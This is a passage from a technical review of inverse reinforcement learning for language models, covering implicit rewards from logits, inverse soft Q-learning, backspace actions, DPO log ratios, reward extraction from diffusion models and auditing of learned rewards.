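The soft value of a state, which the maximum-entropy model used to score roads, sums up everything that can follow from that state. Write $V(s)$ for it. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted soft value of the next state $s'$. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

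The last formula is the softmax, which language models apply to their logits, the raw scores they compute for every token in the vocabulary. We can therefore treat the logits as Q-values. The value of a partial text is then the log of the sum of the exponentials of its logits. Rearranging the first formula gives a reward for any token, $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) developed this approach for control problems. It proved that, for a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so a search over Q-functions still covers every reward. The method still compares the expert's reward with the best policy's, but it can compute the latter without samples. The best policy's expected total reward, including the entropy bonus, is by definition the value of the starting state, $V(s_0)$. This turns two nested problems into a single maximisation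 that is concave in $Q$, so any local optimum is also a global one. That guarantee no longer holds when $Q$ is a neural network, because the network's outputs are not concave in its parameters. On control benchmarks, the rewards computed from the learned Q-functions correlated strongly with the true ones.

If the value at the end of a text is zero, $V(s_0)$ equals the sum of the discounted drops $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ along any sequence, including the expert's. For one expert token, the expert's reward minus the best policy's is then

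$$\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]=Q(s,a)-V(s)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The next value cancels and only the log-probability is left. Without any restriction on the reward, then, IRL from demonstrations is maximum-likelihood training, which is also what happened with the three answers A, B and C. (*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this equivalence to argue that a fine-tuned model already contains a reward.)

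Garg and colleagues restrict the reward by penalising its square, which corresponds to measuring the gap between expert and policy with the $\chi^2$ divergence instead of the KL divergence. Wulfmeier and colleagues rearranged their objective so that the likelihood term stands on its own:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

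The expression inside the square is the implicit reward, up to a constant scale. It is zero when the value falls from one state to the next by the token's surprisal, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives plain maximum likelihood. Every quantity in the loss comes from the logits on expert text, so training needs no samples from the model.

### One token with numbers

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "blue", "clear" and "falling", and gives them logits 2, 1 and 0 after the text "The color of the sky is". The exponentials add up to 11.11, so $V(s)=\log 11.11=2.41$. The expert's token, "blue", has log-probability $2-2.41=-0.41$, which is a probability of 0.67. If the value after "blue" is 1.5 and $\gamma=1$, the implicit reward is $2-1.5=0.5$, and its square is 0.25. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss for this token is $0.41+0.125=0.53$, compared with 0.41 under plain likelihood.

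One way to remove the penalty is to subtract 0.5 from all three logits. This lowers $V(s)$ to 1.91 without changing the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect the softmax. The loss for the preceding token, "is", contains $V(s)$ as its next value, so that token's implicit reward goes up by 0.5. Adjustments at one token therefore pass back to the tokens before it, and this link, which next-token training lacks, is how information about the rest of the sequence reaches earlier choices.

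The extra term would not constrain the policy if each prompt had only one demonstration and the network could set the overall level of its logits independently in every state. The network could then make each state's value equal to the total surprise of the remaining tokens, which would reduce the squared term to zero without changing any probabilities. With several demonstrations for a prompt, the prompt's value can match the total surprise of all of them only if they are equally probable, so the term pushes their probabilities together. Real networks share parameters across states and can't adjust the levels so freely, so experiments are needed to determine whether the term improves the policy.

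### Accuracy, diversity and cost

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, using T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were GSM8k (school math word problems), XSUM (one-sentence summaries of news articles), TLDR (summaries of online posts) and WMT22 (English-to-German translation, with 285 million examples). They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, a score for the overlap among a model's outputs, so a lower score means more variety.

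On T5, the extra term slightly improved accuracy and summary scores, most clearly on mathematics, and improved diversity more. Adding an entropy bonus to plain likelihood can also increase diversity, but accuracy suffers more. On XSUM, a bonus of weight 0.1 ruined the larger of the two models tested. The entropy bonus spreads probability at each token without considering what follows, and Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that a method that considers whole sequences can spread it more usefully.

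The PaLM 2 experiments used one fixed $\lambda$ per task and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The value term improved scores at low temperatures on all three tasks tested. At settings where both models were less accurate, plain likelihood sometimes did as well. In translation, the value term also reduced the benefit of beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end, as one would expect if training had already taught the model to look ahead.

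The term also protected against overfitting. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, the likelihood-trained model's scores fell as training went on, while the new method's scores did not. But the models were weak by current standards. Even the largest T5 solved well under a fifth of the GSM8k problems without a calculator, so the experiments cannot show whether the gains would hold in much stronger models.

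On the smallest model, the offline method takes little more time than ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the time for one update in milliseconds. The adversarial method trains a separate network to distinguish expert text from the model's text.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Inverse soft Q-learning | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| Adversarial imitation | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
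| Generating a batch of samples | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

The overhead is 4% on the base model, but 44% and 31% on the larger ones. The likelihood batches were smaller, which makes likelihood training look somewhat faster than it is. Any method that needs fresh samples, including the adversarial one, also takes the additional time in the last row. An online version of inverse soft Q-learning on T5-base would take 639 ms per step, more than three times as long as a likelihood update.

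### What the extracted reward tracks

Wulfmeier and colleagues also compared the implicit reward of complete outputs with the usual score for each task. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the outputs in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. On TLDR, the reward's correlation with ROUGE-1, a count of words shared with a reference summary, was 0.64, compared with −0.05 when the same formula was applied to a model trained by plain likelihood. The corresponding correlations were 0.43 and −0.05 with BLEU on WMT22, and 0.17 and −0.02 with calculator-assisted accuracy on GSM8k. The correlation for mathematics is probably low because accuracy depends only on the final number, not on the tokens that lead up to it. On WMT22, a larger $\lambda$ gave a higher correlation.

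These figures come from the online version of the method, which mixes in 10% of the model's own samples. It applies the squared term to both expert and sampled tokens, but the likelihood term only to expert tokens. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that they needed the samples for consistent correlations across tasks, so the offline version takes less compute but does not give an equally informative reward. This makes sense because the outputs to be scored came from the model, and offline training doesn't train the values of states that experts do not reach.

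With $\gamma=1$ and a final value of zero, the intermediate values cancel along an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and its total reward is $\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$. The reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as the model's log-probabilities do. (With a discount below 1, the values cancel only partially.) The correlations cover a whole validation set, in which $V(x)$ varies from prompt to prompt, so part of the 0.64 may arise because $V(x)$ tracks which posts are easy to summarise. In a likelihood-trained model, nothing fixes the overall level of the logits, so $V(x)$ is arbitrary and could outweigh any information in the log-probabilities. Comparing several answers to one prompt would test more directly whether better answers get higher rewards.

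### Why the model's own samples added little accuracy

In the GSM8k tests with T5-base, adding the model's own samples to imitation learning made the outputs considerably more varied but hardly more accurate. Using these samples is supposed to fix compounding errors.

Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a toy problem. An agent must walk along a row of squares to a goal, and 10% of the time it makes the wrong move and may end up on a side square. In one version it can step back from the side square, and in the other it cannot. The demonstrations contain no mistakes, so they never show how to step back. When return was possible, the agent that also trained on its own attempts succeeded over 11% more often than the one that trained only on demonstrations. When return was impossible, the difference was within the margin of error.

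Ordinary text generation is like the second version. After writing a wrong word, a model can only add more words, and no continuation returns it to a state from the demonstrations. Its own samples reveal where it goes wrong but give it no way to undo the error. It can still write "no, that is wrong" and start again, but polished answers contain few examples of this.

### A backspace action

The obvious remedy is to let the model delete tokens. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already done this, also with inverse soft Q-learning. It added a backspace action to the vocabulary that removes the last token. Backspace turns "The color of the sky is green" back into "The color of the sky is", a state the experts did visit. Deleting from the end takes little computation because the model can reuse what it stored for the shorter text. Most other edits would force it to reprocess everything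 after the changed word.

Human text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon inserted a random token followed by a backspace into training sequences with a small probability. Their loss is closely related to the one above. It applies the squared penalty in equal parts to demonstrations and the model's own samples, and it approaches a weighted form of maximum likelihood as the penalty shrinks. To save time, they stored samples and used each about eight times before replacing it.

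Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 5,000 addition and subtraction problems in various number bases. SequenceMatch was more accurate than maximum likelihood and than behaviour cloning trained on the data with inserted errors. Its advantage was small without inserted errors, because the data then had no examples of backspacing. SequenceMatch helped more when the inserted errors were wrong digits, which resemble real mistakes, than when they were tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary. They also gave the trained model four solutions that began with wrong digits. The model deleted the wrong digits every time, and two of the four final answers printed in the paper are correct.

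On web text, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones, and maximum likelihood scored 0.85. Maximum likelihood with backspaces in the data scored 0.84, so adding backspaces did not help without SequenceMatch's loss. A rival method that penalises repetition scored 0.89, and both its score and SequenceMatch's had a margin of error of 0.02. In English-to-French translation, SequenceMatch scored 36 to 37 BLEU against 31, though with margins of up to 4 points. For long texts, each SequenceMatch training step took over five times as long as a maximum likelihood step.

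Work on correctable text has since moved away from inverse RL. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) trained small models to insert, delete and move a cursor anywhere in a text, using plain imitation of artificial editing sequences. Some sequences include typing a wrong token, deleting it and typing the right one. The loss skips the wrong token, so the model learns to delete mistakes without learning to make them. The trained models had at least a 0.85 probability of deleting a token they had just repeated and at most a 0.04 probability of deleting a correct one, but they rarely caught a plausible wrong word. The ability to edit did not make the texts better overall. Two of three AI judges clearly preferred an ordinary left-to-right model of the same size, and the third saw little difference. The method did better at revising existing drafts, where it beat a matched rewriting model on a standard editing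 score in a third of the steps.

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several passes, can also revise tokens they have already written. *BackPlay* (2026) describes add-on modules that estimate whether each written token is correct, so that the model can mask the doubtful ones and fill them in again. According to *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the diffusion model LLaDA2.1 is trained to correct random wrong tokens, but in use it has to correct its own errors, which look quite different. The proposed solution is to train the model on its own errors, much as DAgger trains a robot on the states it reaches.

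### Value functions after 2024

*Language Model Distillation* (Yu, Li and Zhang, 2025) applies inverse soft Q-learning to distillation, where a small model learns from a large one. The large model's probabilities are available for every token, so the method restricts the values to the most likely tokens that together hold 80% of the probability, which reduces the set of actions from the whole vocabulary to a few tokens. A Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, learning from one with 3 billion, reached a ROUGE-L score of 27.8 on instruction-following. Fine-tuning on the large model's answers gave 24.7, and MiniLLM, an RL method that generates new text during training, gave 26.7. Training took 0.8 hours, compared with 10.7 for MiniLLM.

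Little of this gain comes from the value function. When Yu and colleagues removed the squared term, the score fell only from 27.8 to 27.4. By the cancellation above, the remaining objective is ordinary likelihood over the reduced vocabulary. Restoring the full vocabulary had a larger effect, lowering the score to 26.6. The results still support the offline method as a lower-compute alternative to RL.

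Gains have been larger for agents that act over many steps and can practise. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) learned a reward for each step from 10,000 expert demonstrations and a similar number of the agent's own attempts. The resulting agent succeeded 86.6% of the time, while an agent fine-tuned on the same demonstrations succeeded 63.4% of the time. The fine-tuned agent had no practice, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of practice. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) keeps the aim of Wulfmeier and colleagues but drops the value function. It obtains its reward from a classifier that separates demonstrations from the model's own answers.

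## Recovering a reward from models that are already trained

The methods so far obtain a reward by training a model. One can also compute a reward from the difference between two existing models, such as a language model before and after fine-tuning.

### The log ratio as a reward

If we have a reference model and the best policy for an unknown reward, we can solve for the reward using the formula for that policy. The reward is $\beta$ times the log of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. The log ratio therefore ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as the reward does, but we cannot use it to compare answers to different prompts.

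The algebra works for any two models, provided the reference model gives some probability to everything the other one produces. The log ratio is therefore not necessarily a good reward. If someone fine-tunes a model on text full of spelling mistakes, for example, the log ratio will reward spelling mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, rests on this identity. A reward model ordinarily learns from such a pair by maximising $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, the modelled probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO puts log ratios in place of the rewards and minimises

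$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. Training updates the policy directly, without a separate reward network, and anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can still compute the implicit reward. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, this reward can be split into a contribution from each token.

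Subtracting the reference model's log-probability can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a tuned model gives a curt answer a log-probability of −5 and a thorough answer −40, while the reference, the model before tuning, gave them −4 and −45. The tuned model's log-probability alone ranks the curt answer higher, mainly because it has fewer tokens. The log ratios are −1 for the curt answer and +5 for the thorough one, so they rank the thorough answer higher.

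### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

DPO needs preference pairs, but *Beyond Imitation* obtains a reward from a model trained only on demonstrations. It first proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, with no discounting and no penalty on the reward. The proof extends the cancellation for a single token to a whole answer. The values of successive states cancel, and the value after the final token is zero by convention, which leaves only the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Fine-tuning maximizes this same sum, so the logits of a fine-tuned model are a valid solution for $Q$.

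Since fine-tuning leaves the values $V$ arbitrary, the token reward $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$ is arbitrary too. The paper addresses this with a 1999 result on reward shaping, which shows that adding a term of the form $F(s_{t+1})-F(s_t)$ to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged, because the terms add up to a constant over a whole answer. The values can therefore be dropped and the log-probabilities used as token rewards.

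But the model can learn little from RL on that reward. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy for the reward $\log\pi$ is $\pi$ itself. With a smaller bonus, RL concentrates the policy on the answers that were already most probable.

Two guarantees in the paper are also weaker than they look, so the case for the method has to rest on its experimental results. The first bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy divided by $\mu$, which measures how strongly a penalty on the reward curves. The equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no such penalty, so in the case that matters $\mu$ is zero and the bound places no limit on the error. The second guarantee is that if RL raises the recovered reward by $m$, it raises the true reward by at least $m-2H\delta$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\delta$ is the largest error in any token's reward. The experiments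 allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and at that length, if $\delta$ is 0.01, the true reward could rise by about 20 less than the recovered reward.

### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers an answer's total, and a policy that maximises the total learns to stop early. *Beyond Imitation* corrects for this with a baseline, a checkpoint saved halfway through the same fine-tuning run:

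$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. The formula for the best policy implies that RL on this reward pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it. The halfway checkpoint worked best, while an early one gave a noisy reward and a late one gave almost none.

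The training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, keeps both models fixed and repeats four steps:

1. Sample answers to the training prompts from the current policy.
2. Score every token with $\hat r$.
3. For each token, add up the rewards from that token to the end of the answer.
4. Change the log-probability of each token in proportion to its sum.

In one example, the researchers changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to an overtime-pay problem. The reward fell at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens. Although this is a single example, it shows how a reward for each token can help locate an error that a single score for the answer would not pinpoint.

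They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, many of them written by other language models, and used the same prompts for RL. GPT-4o then compared each new model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts in per cent, where 50 means no improvement over fine-tuning. SPIN and GSIL are other methods that also use only demonstrations and the model's own answers.

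| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 55.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| GSIL | 58.1 | 56.2 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 60.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| Same reward, given only at the end | 57.9 | 55.9 | 46.6 | 65.6 |
| Value terms kept | 58.8 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| Log-probability without baseline | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 |

The full method won between 55% and 67% of comparisons on two further sets of prompts. These win rates are not adjusted for length, and judge models tend to favour longer answers, so part of the gain may come from length. Giving the whole reward at the end lowered scores by only a few points on three models, but made Mistral perform worse than it did with fine-tuning alone.

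Without the baseline, the trained model lost to the fine-tuned one in 11 of 12 comparisons. Length is a plausible explanation, but the variant with value terms complicates it. Its formula has no checkpoint either, and differs from the plain log-probability only by terms that depend on the state. The paper proves that such terms don't change the average gradient, yet this variant scored 8 to 14 points higher than the plain log-probability. The gap may come from noise in the gradients, or from the value that the logits imply after the last token, which the proof sets to zero. The ablation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline as cleanly as it seems to.

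### The pretrained model as the baseline

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from a different problem and derive a log ratio against the pretrained model. They look for a policy whose outputs match the experts' as closely as possible while its KL divergence from the pretrained model stays small. For any reward, the best policy has a closed form, so they can substitute the log ratio for the reward. If the mismatch is measured by total variation (half the summed absolute differences between two distributions), the objective becomes the log-probability of the expert answers minus terms that do not depend on the policy's parameters, so it has the same gradient as fine-tuning. On this account, fine-tuning and DPO learn the same kind of implicit reward from different data.

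Strictly, the formula used for total variation holds only when rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and the log ratio of a long answer can easily fall outside that range. The result is another form of the earlier finding that IRL without limits on the reward reduces to maximum likelihood.

The derivation does reveal a practical problem: the pretrained model drops out of the gradient, so nothing in the fine-tuning loss keeps the policy close to it. Wang and colleagues compensated by fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate. This raised the win rate after DPO on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B. But when SimPO, a relative of DPO, followed the fine-tuning, the smaller rate lowered Mistral's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 22.6% to 14.9%. A smaller learning rate can help for many reasons, so these results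 support the theory only weakly.

They also tested whether logits behave like values. They gave several models the same step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and ranked the steps by the value that each model's logits implied. The rankings agreed closely between models fine-tuned on different parts of one dataset, and less closely between models with different training. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model could also share an arbitrary level in their logits.

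### A reward from one model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, do without the second model. They insert a language model's logits into the formula for the token reward and add up the results. The total is again $\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$, so of two answers to the same question, the more probable one gets the higher reward.

That rule did surprisingly well on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the best method that asked the same Qwen model for a verdict. Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code.

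Instructions in the prompt change the reward. When Li and colleagues told the model to judge as an academic, it picked the preferred answer in 76.9% of academic comparisons but 52.6% of entertainment ones. With an entertainment instruction, it did so in 30.4% of academic comparisons and 72.1% of entertainment ones. A single trained reward model can't be adjusted in a comparable way without retraining.

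The test doesn't fully support the claim that training on next-token prediction produces this reward without any further training. Qwen's developers had already tuned the Instruct model on preference data, so some of its agreement with human preferences may come from that tuning. A pretrained model without it would be a fairer test.

Li and colleagues also prove that RL on this reward can improve on the model that supplied it. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the log-probability of any token. The bound on the original model's loss relative to the expert grows as $H^2\epsilon$, and the bound after RL grows as $H\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward with an entropy bonus. The true reward of an answer is then its log-probability under the expert, up to a constant for the prompt. The model's log-probability for a whole answer is off by at most $H\epsilon$,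 so its most probable answer can be at most $2H\epsilon$ worse than any other, which gives the second bound.

The theorem compares policies by reward alone, without the entropy bonus. A policy that always gave the expert's most likely answer would therefore score higher than the expert, whose answers vary. The gain in the theorem comes from concentrating on probable answers, which reduces diversity. Li and colleagues note that repeating the procedure gives no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for its reward.

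In Li and colleagues' experiment, RL with this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. They used a KL coefficient of 0.01. If the penalty is relative to the same base model, the best policy for that objective raises the base model's probabilities to the power of 101, so an answer that starts out 10% more probable than another would end up about 15,000 times more probable. Real training stops far short of this, but it also shifts probability toward answers that were already likely, which may suit mathematics better than open-ended writing. Li and colleagues ran no control with a different reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from this one. They also warn that the model may reward itself for errors and prejudices that were common in its training data.

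### The near-zero correlations

Wulfmeier and colleagues applied the same formula to likelihood-trained models and found almost no correlation between the reward and the quality of the output. Their finding seems to contradict the results above, but both can be true of the same model because the two studies compared different things.

Suppose the logits imply a value of 30 for one prompt and 10 for another. For the first prompt, a good answer has log-probability −12 and a bad one −15, giving rewards of 18 and 15. For the second, the good answer has −8 and the bad one −11, giving 2 and −1. The better answer gets the higher reward on both prompts, but the bad answer to the first prompt outscores the good answer to the second by 13. RM-Bench compares answers within a prompt, whereas Wulfmeier and colleagues ranked outputs across prompts. Their correlation could therefore be close to zero even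 if every comparison within a prompt were correct.

A missing baseline cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also had no baseline and still reached 70%. The baseline seems to matter more once RL maximises the reward and can exploit its bias towards short answers. A baseline might also raise correlations across prompts, since subtracting a checkpoint's log-probability removes much of the effect of prompt difficulty, but neither *Beyond Imitation* nor Wulfmeier and colleagues measured this.

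The choice of quality measure explains little by itself. The same word-overlap scores correlated well with the reward from inverse soft Q-learning, so they can detect a signal. Mathematics may be an exception, because probability barely separated right from wrong math answers on RM-Bench, even within a prompt.

The source of the samples may still matter. Wulfmeier and colleagues scored text that the models had generated, while RM-Bench supplies its own answers. Dense-Path REINFORCE also scores the policy's own text and learns from it, so generated text can still carry the signal, at least when there is a baseline. In the correlation study, the comparison model had trained on some of its own samples and the likelihood-trained model had not, so the study can't separate the effect of the samples from that of the value term.

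The arbitrary level of the logits is therefore the most likely cause, but no experiment in these papers separates its effect from those of the other possible causes. Separating them would require scoring the same model's answers with and without a baseline, both within and across prompts.

### The difference between two diffusion models

For images the log ratio itself is out of reach, because the probability of a finished image is intractable, but its gradient is easy to get. At each noise level $t$, a diffusion model estimates the score $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, the direction in which to change a noisy image $x$ to make it more probable. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, subtract the score of a base model, $s^{(1)}$, from that of an expert model, $s^{(2)}$, and look for a function $\rho$ with

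$$\nabla_x\rho(x,t)=s^{(2)}(x,t)-s^{(1)}(x,t).$$

If both scores are exact, $\rho$ is the log ratio of the two densities plus a constant. They call it the relative reward.

Suppose the base model samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expert from one with mean 1 and the same variance. Without noise, their scores are $-x$ and $1-x$. The difference, which is the gradient of the reward, is 1 everywhere, so the reward is $x$ plus a constant. Adding this gradient to the base model's score gives the expert's score, while adding it twice gives the score of a distribution with mean 2. The reward keeps rising past the expert's mean because it reflects only the direction in which the expert differs from the base.

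Nuti and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, exactly one correction to the base model's denoising steps reproduces the expert's whole denoising process. This correction is the difference between the expert's steps and the base model's. It need not be the gradient of any reward, however. If the correction's arrows circulate around a point, for example, no reward can have them as its gradient, because someone following them would go uphill all the way round and still return to the starting height. When both models' scores are exact, their difference is always a gradient, since each score is the gradient of a log density. The relative reward then exists and is unique up to a constant at each noise level.

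Trained networks are only approximations, so the difference between their outputs may not be exactly a gradient field. Nuti and colleagues therefore use the gradient field closest to it in squared distance. This field is also unique if the squared difference has a finite integral, and the gradient of a smooth function can approximate it arbitrarily closely. In practice, they add noise to examples, run both diffusion models on them, and train a small reward network so that its gradient matches the difference between the models' outputs. This requires no simulator or RL.

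They first tested the method on navigation, where the right answer is known. In each of four mazes they trained a base model on trips between random points and eight experts on trips to fixed goals. The recovered reward peaked at the expert's true goal in 78% of cases. They then used recovered rewards to steer weak models of three simulated walking and running robots. This raised the average score from 27.8 to 32.4, mostly because of one robot, while steering with a classifier trained to tell base from expert trajectories left it at 27.8. In theory an ideal classifier contains the same log ratio, but steering uses its gradient, and a classifier can label trajectories correctly without having a useful gradient. The rewards also raised the average score of stronger models that had played no part in the extraction from 71.4 to 78.8, compared with 75.7 for the classifier.

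For images, the base was Stable Diffusion and the expert was Safe Stable Diffusion, which has the same weights but steers each denoising step away from a list of undesirable content. The prompts came from a collection designed to elicit unsafe images. The recovered reward separated the two models' images with over 90% accuracy. Nuti and colleagues also decoded the highest- and lowest-scoring images in sample batches. The high-scoring images were harmless, while the low-scoring ones typically showed violent, hateful or disturbing content.

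The 90% figure measures how well the reward identifies which model made an image. The evidence linking the reward to harm comes from inspecting images with extreme rewards, without a count of how often the reward misjudged an image. The test was also favourable because the two models differed only in a safety mechanism. Two models with different training data would differ in many ways, and the relative reward would combine all those differences.

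### Inferring the objective of a finished language model

An auditor could use the same idea to find out what training has taught a model to favour. But the log ratio requires probabilities from both models and gives only a number for each answer, which explains little. Two studies instead compare sampled outputs and fit a simple reward to them.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward they already knew. They first used RL, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, to make two small Pythia language models (70 million and 410 million parameters) less toxic. To recover that reward, they treated the tuned model's harmless outputs as expert behaviour and the original model's toxic outputs as inferior. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the original model's internal representation of a text. Training widens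 the gap between the scores of the two kinds of output, with a heavier penalty whenever a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one.

The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or harmless with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, slightly better than the true reward. That is good for detecting toxicity, but a faithful reconstruction would have repeated the true reward's mistakes. Training also used sentences that people had already labelled as toxic or harmless, so part of the accuracy reflects those labels. An auditor who doesn't know what a model's training rewarded wouldn't have such labels.

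Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. On one set of prompts, the smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. The larger model's rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, about the same as under the true reward (22.2%). When the initial RL had gone badly, the recovered reward was also poor, and training on it made the smaller model more toxic than it had been at the start.

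Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards were about equally good at classifying sentences but assigned very different scores, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as useful because a practitioner can choose among the rewards. It is a problem for an audit, because an auditor cannot tell from the data which of them the model's training used.

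Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, make that uncertainty explicit by inferring a distribution over rewards. Their reward is again a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(y)$ of features from a fixed encoder. Before seeing any data, they give every weight a normal distribution around zero. For each prompt they pair an output of the aligned model, $y^+$, with one of the baseline model, $y^-$, and assume that the first is preferable with probability

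$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the weights after the data, which they approximate with independent normal distributions.

The width of that distribution shows how well the data determine each part of the reward. For example, if a weight is near zero with a prior variance of 1, and $\alpha=1$, a pair whose outputs differ by 1 in the corresponding feature adds about 1/4 to the precision (the inverse of the variance). After 100 such pairs, the standard deviation has fallen from 1 to about 0.2. If another feature never differs within a pair, its weight keeps a standard deviation of 1 no matter how many pairs are added. A method that returns a single reward would give a value for each weight without showing this difference in uncertainty.

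The audit by Bou and colleagues has three stages. They first infer the distribution over rewards. They then add data in rounds to see whether the distribution narrows, and test it with unfamiliar prompts and irrelevant keywords, which should increase uncertainty if the reward is sound. In the optional last stage, they train the baseline model on the average reward and compare the result with training on the true reward. They report similar training curves and reductions in toxicity for the two rewards, and they also extended the method to helpfulness.

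A narrowing distribution is only limited evidence that the recovered reward is correct. Under this model, each new pair adds precision almost automatically, even if no weighted sum of the chosen features resembles the true objective. In that case, the distribution settles on whichever wrong reward fits the data best. The retraining stage offers some protection, but it requires comparison with the true reward, which an auditor of someone else's model would rarely have. Two rewards can also produce the same behaviour on the test prompts but different behaviour on others.

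## Training a reward model to tell demonstrations from model outputs

Computing a log ratio requires the probability of an answer under both models. Human-written demonstrations come without probabilities, but a classifier can still estimate the ratio using only examples of demonstrations and model outputs.

### A classifier's score as a log ratio

Take equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, and train a critic $D(x,y)$ to give the probability that the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a demonstration. Let $p$ be the distribution that the demonstrations come from. The usual classification objective is

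$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log D(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log(1-D(x,y))\big].$$

Each possible answer contributes $p\log D+\pi\log(1-D)$, which is largest when

$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ is the critic's logit, the raw score it computes before converting it to a probability. The best critic's logit is therefore the log ratio of the two densities, and it can serve as a reward.

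In the earlier three-answer example, the expert shares were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best critic outputs 0.58, 0.40 and 0.33 for these answers, and its logits are 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. These logits equal the rewards from maximum likelihood, and the best policy under these rewards matches the experts, so a perfect critic would need training only once.

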